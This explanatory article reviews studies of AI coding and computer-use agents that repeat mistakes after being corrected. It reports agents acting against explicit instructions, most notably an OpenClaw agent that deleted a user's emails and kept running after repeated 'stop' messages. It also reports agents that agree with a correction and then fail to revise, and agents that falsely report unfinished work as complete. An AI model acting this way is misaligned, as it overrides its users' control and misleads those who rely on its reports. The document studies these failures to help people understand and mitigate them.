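| Fresh session without the correction | Fresh session with the correction | Original session at turn 40 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm in 18 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | A strong habit that the correction usually overrides |
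| npm in 18 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | A strong habit, and a correction that lost its effect during the session |
| npm in 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | Something in the session, such as copied commands |

The second row shows how a training habit can combine with another cause. Compaction may remove the correction, after which the agent returns to its habit. Someone reading the log might blame only one of the two when the lapse needed both. This is also a reason not to treat Tang and colleagues' figure of 2.44% for episodes labeled "default-driven override" as the share in which training played a part.

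Existing code can make a repeated mistake look like a habit from training. Suppose a user has the agent change the error handling in one part of a project, but the old style remains in another. If the agent then uses the old style in a new file in the second part, it may be imitating the files there. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted a style in 96% of runs when three examples of it were among the files most closely related to the new feature. They adopted it in only 4% when the three examples were in a similar but separate part of the application, because the closely related files still used the other style. A fresh session in the same project would reproduce this mistake even if training had nothing to do with it, so the test should include a version of the project without the old-style code. If the mistake comes from training, it should still appear there.

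## Agreeing with a correction and then repeating the mistake

When an agent replies "You're right, I'll fix that", the user may assume that it will repair the current work and avoid the same mistake later. The reply guarantees neither. In the invented npm session, the three steps would look like this:

| Step | In the npm session | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Agent writes "You're right, this project uses pnpm" | One sentence |
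| Revision | Agent deletes the version record that npm created and runs `pnpm install` | Finding and changing everything the mistake affected |
| Later compliance | Agent uses pnpm at turns 22 and 40 | Following the correction every time it applies |

An agent can also agree with a correction and then apply it only partly. For example, an agent told to use pnpm instead of npm might run `pnpm install` but leave npm's `package-lock.json` in the project. The next person to open the project may then reasonably conclude that it uses npm.

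### Why an acknowledgement changes so little

A model can apologize without any information about what went wrong, because a complaint is enough to make an apology likely to come next in the text. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a user who opened a Microsoft Copilot conversation by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, although the conversation contained no earlier answer.

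An agent's apology can affect later turns only as added text in the context, because it doesn't change the files or the model's weights. That text may help a little, since it repeats the user's correction.

When a new session starts, the model's earlier agreement with the correction is no longer in its context. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), models accepted criticism of their harmful output in every session. When researchers sent the original prompts to four of the models in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, the models complied at least 99% of the time, just as they had before the criticism.

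Apologies are also a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer within a conversation. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on their answers and collected 32,340 replies. About a third contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. Keeping the claim was often right, since about 96% of the factual answers were correct and the challenges were stock phrases such as "That's completely false". The results therefore don't show how often models ignore valid corrections.

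An agent may restate a rule accurately and then break it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had agents play poker and write out their estimates and the rule for acting on them. In 13.9% of decisions, the agent's action contradicted the rule it had just written. The rate fell to 6.8% when the agents were told to apply the rule mechanically.

How well an apology predicts the next action depends on the model. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They told a model that it had just betrayed a cooperative opponent, gave it a chance to apologize, and then asked for its next move. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time after apologizing and 41% of the time when it hadn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologized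 and then cooperated.

Mistral Large 3 cooperated after only 48% of its apologies. When both players had betrayed each other, it cooperated less often after apologizing (49%) than after not apologizing (94%). The models chose whether to apologize, so these figures don't show that apologizing affected cooperation. A game that rewards betrayal is also very different from a coding session.

*TellOnce* (2026) examined 32 coding transcripts of roughly a million tokens each and extracted 142 examples of an agent violating a user's correction. It selected only violations, so the examples don't give a failure rate. The paper also describes an "access–compliance gap", in which a system stores a correction, retrieves it and shows it to the agent, but the finished work still violates it.

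### Traces of an abandoned interpretation

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, measured acknowledgement and revision separately. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 290 main tasks in writing, planning and coding, plus some smaller sets of tasks. Each task began with an ambiguous request, and a later message clarified what the user meant.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed rollout, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the tone of a board presentation. The researchers call this kind of carryover "old-hypothesis contamination". A judge model scored each final answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation in its wording, meaning or structure.

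The order of the information affected how often the final answer satisfied the request, even though the models ended up with equivalent information:

| Order | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Lin and colleagues don't rule out other effects of order, such as a bias toward recent text. But a simple recency bias should have helped when the clarification came last, which is when the models did worst.

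The next table shows how often replies acknowledged the clarification and how often they revised the work. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the possible share of replies that acknowledged the clarification without revising the work, assuming both percentages describe the same replies.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Difference in points | Acknowledged but didn't revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
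| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 | 0% to 5.7% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 | 3.1% to 6.7% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 | 7.1% to 13.6% |

In coding, 13.6% of replies didn't revise and 6.5% didn't acknowledge the correction. The share that agreed and then failed to revise was between 7.1%, if every reply that failed to acknowledge also failed to revise, and 13.6%, if no reply failed at both. The 7.1-point gap between the two averages is therefore the minimum for that share, and the true figure may be higher.

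In writing tasks, by contrast, models revised the work more often than they acknowledged the clarification, because they often made the change without mentioning it. An agent that doesn't acknowledge a correction may therefore still have followed it. Even in coding, at least 85% of the replies that acknowledged the clarification also revised the work.

But revising only means that the model changed its behavior in response to the clarification. The result could still be wrong. In a related comparison where the ambiguous request came first, 24.4% of coding answers succeeded, compared with 69.3% of writing answers. Coding answers also had about twice the contamination (0.256 vs. 0.125).

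Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so it graded its own answers and those of a closely related model. If it tends to miss outdated assumptions when writing code, it may also miss them when grading it. Lin and colleagues recommend repeating the study with human evaluators and other model families. The users in the study were clarifying ambiguous requests rather than objecting to mistakes, and the tests ended with the final answer, so the study doesn't measure whether models comply later.

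### Patching and rebuilding

Coding may be harder because an early assumption can shape an interface, the part of a program that other code relies on. Suppose a user asks for a program that emails customers a reminder of their booking. The agent assumes that each customer has only one:

```python
def get_booking(customer_id):
    return db.find_one(customer_id)

def send_reminder(customer_id):
    booking = get_booking(customer_id)
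    email(customer_id, booking.date)
```

The user replies, "Customers can have several bookings." The agent agrees and patches the first function:

```python
def get_booking(customer_id):
    bookings = db.find_all(customer_id)
    return bookings[0]
```

The program now loads every booking, so the agent has changed something relevant. But the function still returns one booking, and `send_reminder` still sends one email. A customer with bookings in May and June gets a reminder for only one of them. Any test that uses a customer with a single booking will pass.

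Rebuilding means starting from the corrected requirement and changing everything that depended on the old one:

```python
def get_bookings(customer_id):
    return db.find_all(customer_id)

def send_reminders(customer_id):
    for booking in get_bookings(customer_id):
        email(customer_id, booking.date)
```

The patch can also cause the agent to repeat the mistake much later. If the user asks for a way to close an account, the agent may find `get_booking`, call it and cancel only one booking. It would again be assuming that each customer has a single booking, this time because of the project's own code. A reminder in the chat might not help unless the agent also changes the function.

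Patching is often fine. If the user had only wanted the email to go out an hour earlier, rebuilding would waste time and risk breaking code that worked. Rebuilding makes sense when the correction changes what a function accepts or returns, how the program stores data, or anything else that other code depends on.

Lin and colleagues tested a prompt they call rollback, which told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified requirement. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the average contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero.

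The paper cautions that this was a small check of the mechanism and doesn't show that a prompt solves the general problem. The percentages are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of the answers still failed after the rollback, so leftover assumptions weren't the main obstacle on these tasks.

Keeping a written record of the task didn't remove the old assumptions either, and such a record can preserve an early guess as if the user had confirmed it. When the model worked from a summary of the conversation instead of the full history, success rose from 43.2% to 48.7%, but contamination also rose, from 0.177 to 0.228. With a single running record of the current state, contamination was 0.295.

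Asking an agent to find its own mistakes has a similar weakness, because it may judge a choice by the same assumption that led to it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the agent instead lists the choices it made, then reopens every one, considers alternatives and checks them against the task description. In the booking example, the list would include "each customer has one booking" even if the agent saw nothing wrong with it.

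### Earlier findings on multi-turn conversations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) had already presented the idea that models hold on to early attempts. The study divided 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting and rewording the instructions wasn't the main cause of the drop.

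The models' best results fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too much on those answers.

In one test by Laban and Hayashi, the user restated every requirement in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the restatement. It scored 90.9% when given the same requirements in a single message with no earlier conversation, so even a complete, recent restatement recovered only about half of the loss. The researchers recommend collecting the requirements and starting a new conversation, which for a corrected agent would mean restarting with the correction included.

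Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in single-turn tests. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, though the judge couldn't use evidence from earlier tool calls, which may have affected the scores.

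To test whether the models' own replies caused the problem, Li and colleagues also replaced the earlier ones with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 13.3 points on coding tasks. Earlier code probably contains useful work as well as bad assumptions, which is a reason to rebuild the affected parts instead of deleting everything the agent wrote.

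Researchers disagree about what causes the losses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can do the tasks but misread incomplete requests. They reduced the losses by having another model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) largely closed the gap by training models to match their own single-turn behavior, which also suggests that the models already had the necessary ability. In all these experiments the user mostly supplied missing information, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens after a user has plainly rejected something.

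### Does training reward apologies over changes?

One proposed explanation is that people prefer agreeable replies, so training teaches models to apologize whether or not they fix the problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training on human preferences could strengthen such a tendency. In their idealized model, training changes the probability of a reply *y* as follows:

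new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · r(y))

Here *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. A small bias in the reward can have a large effect. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write an apology with a poor patch or a plain reply with a proper fix. If the apology earns 0.5 more reward and β is 4, the odds of the apology become e² to 1, a probability of about 88%.

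Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that learned rewards often favored agreement with users' false beliefs. But a user who corrects an agent is usually right, so the agent should agree, and its mistake is failing to make the change. Shapira and colleagues also distinguish learned preferences from rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests. The patched program would fail a test that covers customers with two bookings, regardless of the agent's apology.

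People's preference for agreement may also be weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analyzed three collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but in all three the two replies were most often tied on agreeableness. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

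Training with automated judges can also make a model slightly more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had chosen values likely to produce this effect.

Apologies may also keep people talking. In the ChatGPT logs analyzed in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), apologies were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement. Some came with a corrected answer, however, so users may have continued because of the correction. The finding would matter for training only if developers rewarded engagement.

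Developers can also reward an agent for making a correction, not just agreeing to it. One labeling scheme in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, pairs a rejected response with a better one only if the assistant made a correction and the user accepted it. An apology alone wouldn't qualify, but an accepted correction would, even if it didn't last.

Training plausibly makes models apologize more readily, but none of these studies shows that it rewards apologizing over making the requested change. A direct test would have evaluators compare pairs of replies with identical code, only one of which includes an apology, and then pairs with identical wording, one of which has a better fix. The results would show how much the apology and the fix each contribute to the reward.

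### Can an agent explain why it lapsed?

When an agent repeats a mistake, many users ask it why. The agent answers by writing new text based on its current context, which doesn't include the calculations that produced the earlier command.

Still, models' explanations can help predict their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations are therefore useful evidence of how a model tends to decide, though they don't establish what caused a particular mistake.

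Agents are less reliable when they describe their own habits. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) profiled 18 models on 23 aspects of behavior, such as when they ask the user questions. The models' self-descriptions matched their most common behavior on only about half of these aspects. An agent that writes "I always check the project's instructions first" may be wrong.

Models can also easily produce convincing explanations for bad decisions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models had to explain another agent's clearly wrong actions. They fluently justified 16, 16 and 19 of 20, and the numbers they cited were correct. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a case in which researchers forced a false premise about climate change into an agent's reasoning. The agent's final answer stayed almost the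 same, so the written reasoning evidently didn't determine it.

Suppose the user in the npm session asks about turn 40, and the agent replies, "I followed the README and overlooked your instruction to use pnpm." A reader can check the log to see whether the agent had just read a README that recommends npm, but showing that the README caused the command would take repeated runs with and without that file. "Overlooked" may also be wrong. The agent could write the same reply if compaction had removed the instruction before the command ran and the user's question then brought it back into context.

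## Repeated mistakes by agents that operate a computer

A coding agent can read a file or run a test to check whether it has followed a correction. An agent that operates a computer relies mainly on screenshots, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. There appears to be no published figure for how often these agents repeat a mistake after a user has corrected it, and the closest studies measure something slightly different.

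### Corrections that disappear with old screenshots

A screenshot takes up far more of the context than a line of text, so harnesses often keep only the latest one or few. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studied small agents that can run on a user's own hardware. In its main experiments, the model received the current screenshot, four earlier ones and a written list of its previous actions.

In an invented session with a similar harness, an agent orders office supplies from several online shops:

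| Step | What happens | What the context contains about delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agent selects express delivery at the first shop | The current form |
| After 4 | User takes the mouse, selects standard delivery and hands back control | Nothing new until the next screenshot |
| 5 | Agent places the order | A screenshot showing standard delivery, and the agent's note that it selected express |
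| 12 | Agent selects express delivery at the second shop | The agent's note that it selected express |

By step 12, the oldest screenshot in the context is from step 8, so the context no longer shows the corrected form. The agent's own text is still there and makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake. If the user had typed "use standard delivery at every shop", that sentence would have stayed in the context until compaction.

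Keeping a few more screenshots may not help agents much. Lee and Choi gave agents zero, one or four earlier screenshots. Agents given more screenshots ran out of steps less often, but more often stopped and wrongly reported success. No user corrected these agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer history preserves corrections.

### Corrections made with the mouse

The user in the supplies session may have meant "never pay for express", "this order isn't urgent" or "this shop's express service is unreliable". The form looks the same in all three cases. Closing a window is just as ambiguous, because the user may object to what the agent was doing there or may only want to see what is behind it.

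OpenAI's earlier agents recorded such corrections poorly or not at all. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes a better way to record an intervention, although it covers typed messages rather than mouse movements. If a user's message arrives while the agent is running a series of tool calls, the harness can skip the calls that haven't started and give the model a result for each one, marked as not run. The user can also press "Send now" to interrupt some running tools, and the harness records that the user interrupted them. The model receives this record, followed by the user's message.

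A harness could do something similar after a takeover. In the supplies session, it might add "The user changed delivery from express to standard and gave no reason." The agent could then ask whether to use standard delivery at the other shops too. To write that note, the harness would need to read the names and values of the controls on the page instead of comparing screenshots.

### Actions that can't be undone

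Users can reverse most of a coding agent's bad edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of a project's files. But an email sent by a computer-use agent can't be undone once someone has received it, so repeating a corrected mistake even once can do the damage that the correction was meant to prevent.

The theoretical paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls it "irreversibility blindness" when an agent treats a "Confirm Delete" button like a "Next" button, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The risk depends more on the action than on the kind of agent. Many programs move deleted items to a trash folder, while a coding agent can destroy a live database.

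Blocking a forbidden action is harder when the agent clicks than when it runs shell commands. A hook can search a command for `npm install`, but a click may reach the harness only as a pair of coordinates. When Lee and Choi's system detects a loop, it rejects new actions of the same type within a set distance of the old target. That makes sense while the screen stays the same, but on the next screen the "Delete" button may have moved and a harmless button may be in its place. A harness that can read button labels could block "Delete" wherever it appears, or pause for the user's approval whenever a confirmation window opens.

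### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The agent used command-line mail tools rather than clicking through a mail program, but the case shows how hard it can be to stop an agent once it starts acting.

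Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent by killing all the processes there.

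The first deletion broke a standing rule. Any deletion after 6:01 also repeated a corrected mistake, because Yue had already objected to what the agent was doing. The two failures may have different causes.

Yue attributes the first to the size of the real inbox, which she says triggered compaction and removed her instruction. The controlled inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this plausible, but these accounts don't include the summary the agent was working from. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She said she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

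Compaction doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new messages. The model may have received them and carried on, or the harness may have held them back. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a later version of the documentation, lists some settings that deliver messages between steps and others that hold them until the current run ends. None of these accounts gives the setting on Yue's computer, so it's unclear whether the model had received "Do not do that" when it wrote its next command.

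OpenClaw changed the software within days of the incident, which suggests that delivery was at least part of the problem. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new phrases that make the harness abort a run, and give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of the punctuation it now accepts. The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the new phrases match her messages. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "do not do that to my work emails" wouldn't trigger the abort.

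OpenClaw's more recent documentation still warns that an ordinary request to stop doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The separate `/stop` command cancels the run and reports whether the cancellation succeeded. When a user needs an agent to stop immediately, a control like this is a better choice than another correction in the chat.

It is also unclear how much email Yue permanently lost. In one comment, the agent described moving messages to the trash, from which users can normally restore them for a while. Afterwards, the agent apologized, promised it wouldn't happen again and wrote the approval rule into its memory.

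### Agents that repeat an action after feedback

Computer-use agents often repeat actions even when no user has objected. *GUITester* (2026) describes two agents that kept trying the same action on an unresponsive part of an app until a limit ended the run. They couldn't tell a slow response from a broken button.

Sometimes the agent's own tools cause the loop. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent that opened a menu and took a screenshot to find the right option. Taking the screenshot closed the menu, so the agent kept reopening it indefinitely. If a user had written "choose an option from the menu", the agent would have seemed to ignore the correction while trying to follow it.

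Lee and Choi measured what happened after an agent received feedback about a loop, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Their "Loop Breaker", adapted from *VLAA-GUI* (2026), had the model review its recent actions. If the model judged that it was stuck, the harness added a list of actions to avoid to the next prompt and required a different approach. A separate "Verifier" had the model check any claim that the task was done, and rejected the claim if evidence was missing.

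| Feedback | What happened next | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loop Breaker | Agent repeated the exact action | 61.5% |
| Loop Breaker | Agent repeated the type of action or its target | 64.3% |
| Loop Breaker | Task still failed | 92.8% |
| Verifier | Agent again reported that it was done | 73.4% |
| Verifier | Next action repeated a recent target | 44.3% |
| Verifier | Task still failed | 75.9% |

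These are the closest available figures to a recurrence rate for computer-use agents, but they probably overstate how often a leading agent would ignore a person. The model was small, and it wrote the feedback itself. In one case, it was stuck on a toggle switch and its feedback only restated the instruction to turn the switch on, whereas a user could have explained what to do instead. Lee and Choi don't report how often the agent would have repeated the action without feedback, so the 61.5% doesn't show that the feedback had no effect. The share of tasks solved rose from 35.3% to 37.0% with the Loop Breaker.

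Lee and Choi's own method, CANDID, forces the agent to change its action instead of asking it to. When CANDID detects a loop, it has the model propose four more actions and removes any that match the loop. It also accepts a report that the task is done only if all the model's proposals agree. These measures raised the success rate to 38.8%. The four proposals were all different in 48% of detected loops and all the same in only 8%. The agent could therefore often propose an alternative, but in 84% of loops all four proposals were the same type of action, such as clicks in different places.

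A strict ban on repetition would cause other problems, because screen work often requires the same action several times in a row. A smaller model using the method solved 34.8% of tasks when an action was flagged on its third occurrence, but 33.0% when it was flagged on its second, about the same as without the method. CANDID also compares each action mainly with the last five, so it wouldn't catch the repeated mistake in the supplies session, where the agent selects express delivery again eight steps later.

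### Corrections in the middle of a web task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents can adapt to new instructions partway through a task. It used 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. In the test most like a correction, the agent started with a request that had a wrong detail, such as the date or product. A simulated user corrected the detail once the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it took in an uninterrupted run.

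| Model | Solved without the correction | Solved with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 1% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 18% |

The correction clearly had a large effect, and most of the successes came within about ten actions. The failures are harder to interpret because agents in the comparison runs never received the right detail, so those runs don't show how many tasks the agents could have solved with a correct request from the start. Some of the 46% of tasks that Opus 4.5 failed may have been too hard for it. The models are also about a year old, and the original mistake was the user's rather than the agent's.

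A website can keep a user's earlier request on the screen, so an agent that acknowledges a new instruction may still need to change the page. In one failed run from a related test, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a local art museum. The map's "From" field still contained the old starting point, and the agent based its answer on that route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recalculate both times.

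Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came. Opus 4.5 solved 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths through. They conclude that late messages help large models and hurt smaller ones. The claim about smaller models is doubtful because Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical scores on every website at three of the four timings, which suggests a copying error.

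In another test, the user sent up to three messages, so the agent had to keep following the first while it dealt with the third. Opus 4.5 solved 42% of tasks after all three messages. Every message was supposed to be essential, but the agent had already solved 36% after two, so solving a task doesn't prove that it followed all three.

None of these tests checks whether a correction made on one screen still holds when the same choice comes up on another. A test modeled on the supplies session could have an agent fill in similar delivery forms at ten shops. A user would correct the first form, typing a rule in half the runs and changing the form with the mouse in the other half. The share of express orders at the other nine shops would be the recurrence rate for each kind of correction. The mouse runs would also need a clear sign that the choice applied to every shop, or the agent could reasonably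 treat it as a one-off.

### Which findings from coding agents carry over

The percentages from coding studies shouldn't be applied to computer-use agents, but some of the causes and remedies probably do apply.

| Finding from coding agents | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction can remove a typed correction | Very likely | The summary can omit a rule whatever tools the agent uses, and the controlled inbox experiment involved email |
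| Agents copy failed actions from the transcript | Plausibly | Lee and Choi's agents mostly repeated the exact action, though an unchanged screen could also lead to the same click |
| Stating the right action helps more than rejecting the wrong one | Plausibly | An agent stuck on a control needs another way to use it |
| Old copies of a file can undo a fix | In a different form | Old values can remain in a web form or a program's settings |
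| Coding habits from training can override a correction | Unknown | Agents may have similar habits on a screen, such as accepting default options, but these studies don't test them |
| Hooks can block a banned command | Partly | They work for commands, but a click may not identify the button |
| Tests and version control can catch or reverse a repeat | Mostly not | An inbox has no test suite, and restoring a file doesn't recall an email |

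## The extra work for users

Most of the failures that Tang and colleagues studied made extra work for developers or reduced their trust, but did no damage. A repeated mistake creates several kinds of extra work, and a session log records only some of them.

| Part of the cost | In the invented npm session | Does a log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the repeat | User spots one `npm install` in 40 turns of output | No, because reading leaves no trace |
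| Explaining again | User writes "pnpm, not npm" a second time | Yes |
| Undoing the damage | User or agent deletes npm's version record and reinstalls the packages | Only if the agent does it |
| Checking later work more closely | User reads every later install command, including the correct ones | No |
| Deciding whether to take over | User considers installing packages by hand from now on | Rarely, because the session may just end |

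### How often users step in

SWE-chat has the best public figures on how often users correct or stop an agent. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 public repositories. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, the tool that records them. Baumann and colleagues point out that the data leaves out private company code.

| Measure | Result | Sessions covered |
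|---|---|---|
| User pushed back after the agent's turn | 45.7% of turns | Claude Code |
| User interrupted the agent | 4.5% of turns | Claude Code |
| Agent stopped to ask a clarifying question | About 3% of turns | Claude Code |
| Agent-written code that reached a commit | 59.4% of lines | Those that clearly match a commit containing agent-written code |

Pushback includes first corrections, reports that something is broken and changes of mind, so 45.7% is an upper limit on how often users complained about a repeat. The true rate is probably far lower, since fewer than 4% of the messages in *Programming by Chat* reported a failed fix. The 45.7% is also approximate, because the model that labeled prompts as pushback or not matched human experts in only 79% of test cases. It covers only what users typed and leaves out the time they spent reading and checking.

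The amount of code that didn't survive is also only loosely related to repeated mistakes. Users deleted 29.8% of the lines that agents wrote, and agents rewrote another 8.1%. The rewrites are closer to a measure of the extra work that corrections create, since they typically happen when a user objects and has the agent redo the code. But the user may be objecting to the mistake for the first time. The dataset doesn't include sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, so the true share of discarded code is probably higher.

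It isn't clear that this work is shrinking. The share of code that survived rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September, but the later release has more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents. Rates of pushback and interruption stayed about the same from January to September.

### A simple model of the cost

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a rule applies 20 times in a session and the agent breaks it on 5% of occasions, independently each time. The chance of at least one lapse is

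1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, the agent repeats the mistake once in 20 occasions, but the user doesn't know which one, so they have to check all 20 to be sure of finding it.

Suppose also that each correction has a 50% chance of failing, and that checking one occasion for a lapse takes a minute. The user then needs two corrections per lapse on average (1 ÷ 0.5), and more than three one time in eight. If each correction takes seven minutes, two to explain and five to undo the damage, fixing a lapse takes 14 minutes on average.

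| | Agent lapses 5% of the time | Agent lapses 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one lapse | 64% | 18% |
| Checking all 20 occasions | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Correcting the lapses, on average | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 34 minutes | 23 minutes |

An agent that is five times as reliable reduces the total by only a third, because the user still checks everything.

The user could check less. If each check takes a minute, then at a 5% lapse rate they spend 20 minutes checking for every lapse they find, which is worthwhile only if finding it now rather than later saves more than 20 minutes. At 1%, it has to save more than 100 minutes. It may then be worth checking every command that touches a production database, but not whether every install command uses npm. A sensible user will check a more reliable agent less often, so they will miss a larger share of its remaining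 lapses.

### Noticing repeats and checking later work

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of agent failure, such as ignoring an instruction or misreporting what the agent had done. Users generally expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it could happen. However, users can only report failures they noticed, so this doesn't prove that experience makes a failure easier to spot.

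Checking an agent's work is demanding even when the user doesn't know of a problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A developer reviewing code this way could easily miss a repeated mistake.

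Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them whether it is still following a correction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken. The user in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* responded to this kind of problem by stopping the agent to inspect each regular expression that appeared. Some were appropriate, so the user had to judge each one.

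### Explaining again, undoing and taking over

Few studies measure repeated explanations directly. In *RecalibrateGPT* (Wani, 2026), 12 heavy chatbot users described the corrections they retyped most. One wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The study was a small pilot about chatbots, not coding agents.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) asked staff at the software company JetBrains what had made them lose time when they used AI tools. Of 67 substantive answers about coding agents from people in technical roles, 49% described wrong or poor output, 21% mentioned prompting, managing context and steering, and 18% mentioned verifying the output. The answers don't separate first corrections from repeated ones.

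Kim and colleagues include the cost of extra messages in their score for coding agents:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If an agent meets 90% of the goals but needs 11 further messages where the real user sent 5, its score falls to 45%. The score treats a one-word reply and a long explanation as the same amount of work, and ignores the time users spend reading. In simulated replays of 89 sessions, some agents were told to avoid actions that the original user had objected to, and others were told to repeat them. The agents told to avoid them won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. This suggests that avoiding known mistakes gives better results for less effort, though the experiment was designed to test the simulated users.

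Undoing a mistake can take longer than explaining it. A participant in Mittal and colleagues' study described reviewing everything an agent had changed, discarding it all and redoing the fix by hand. The participant still rated the failure only "slightly serious", so severity ratings can be a poor guide to how much work a failure causes. Users can avoid some of this work by stopping the agent early. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interruptions came just after the agent had finished a plan, before it could change any code.

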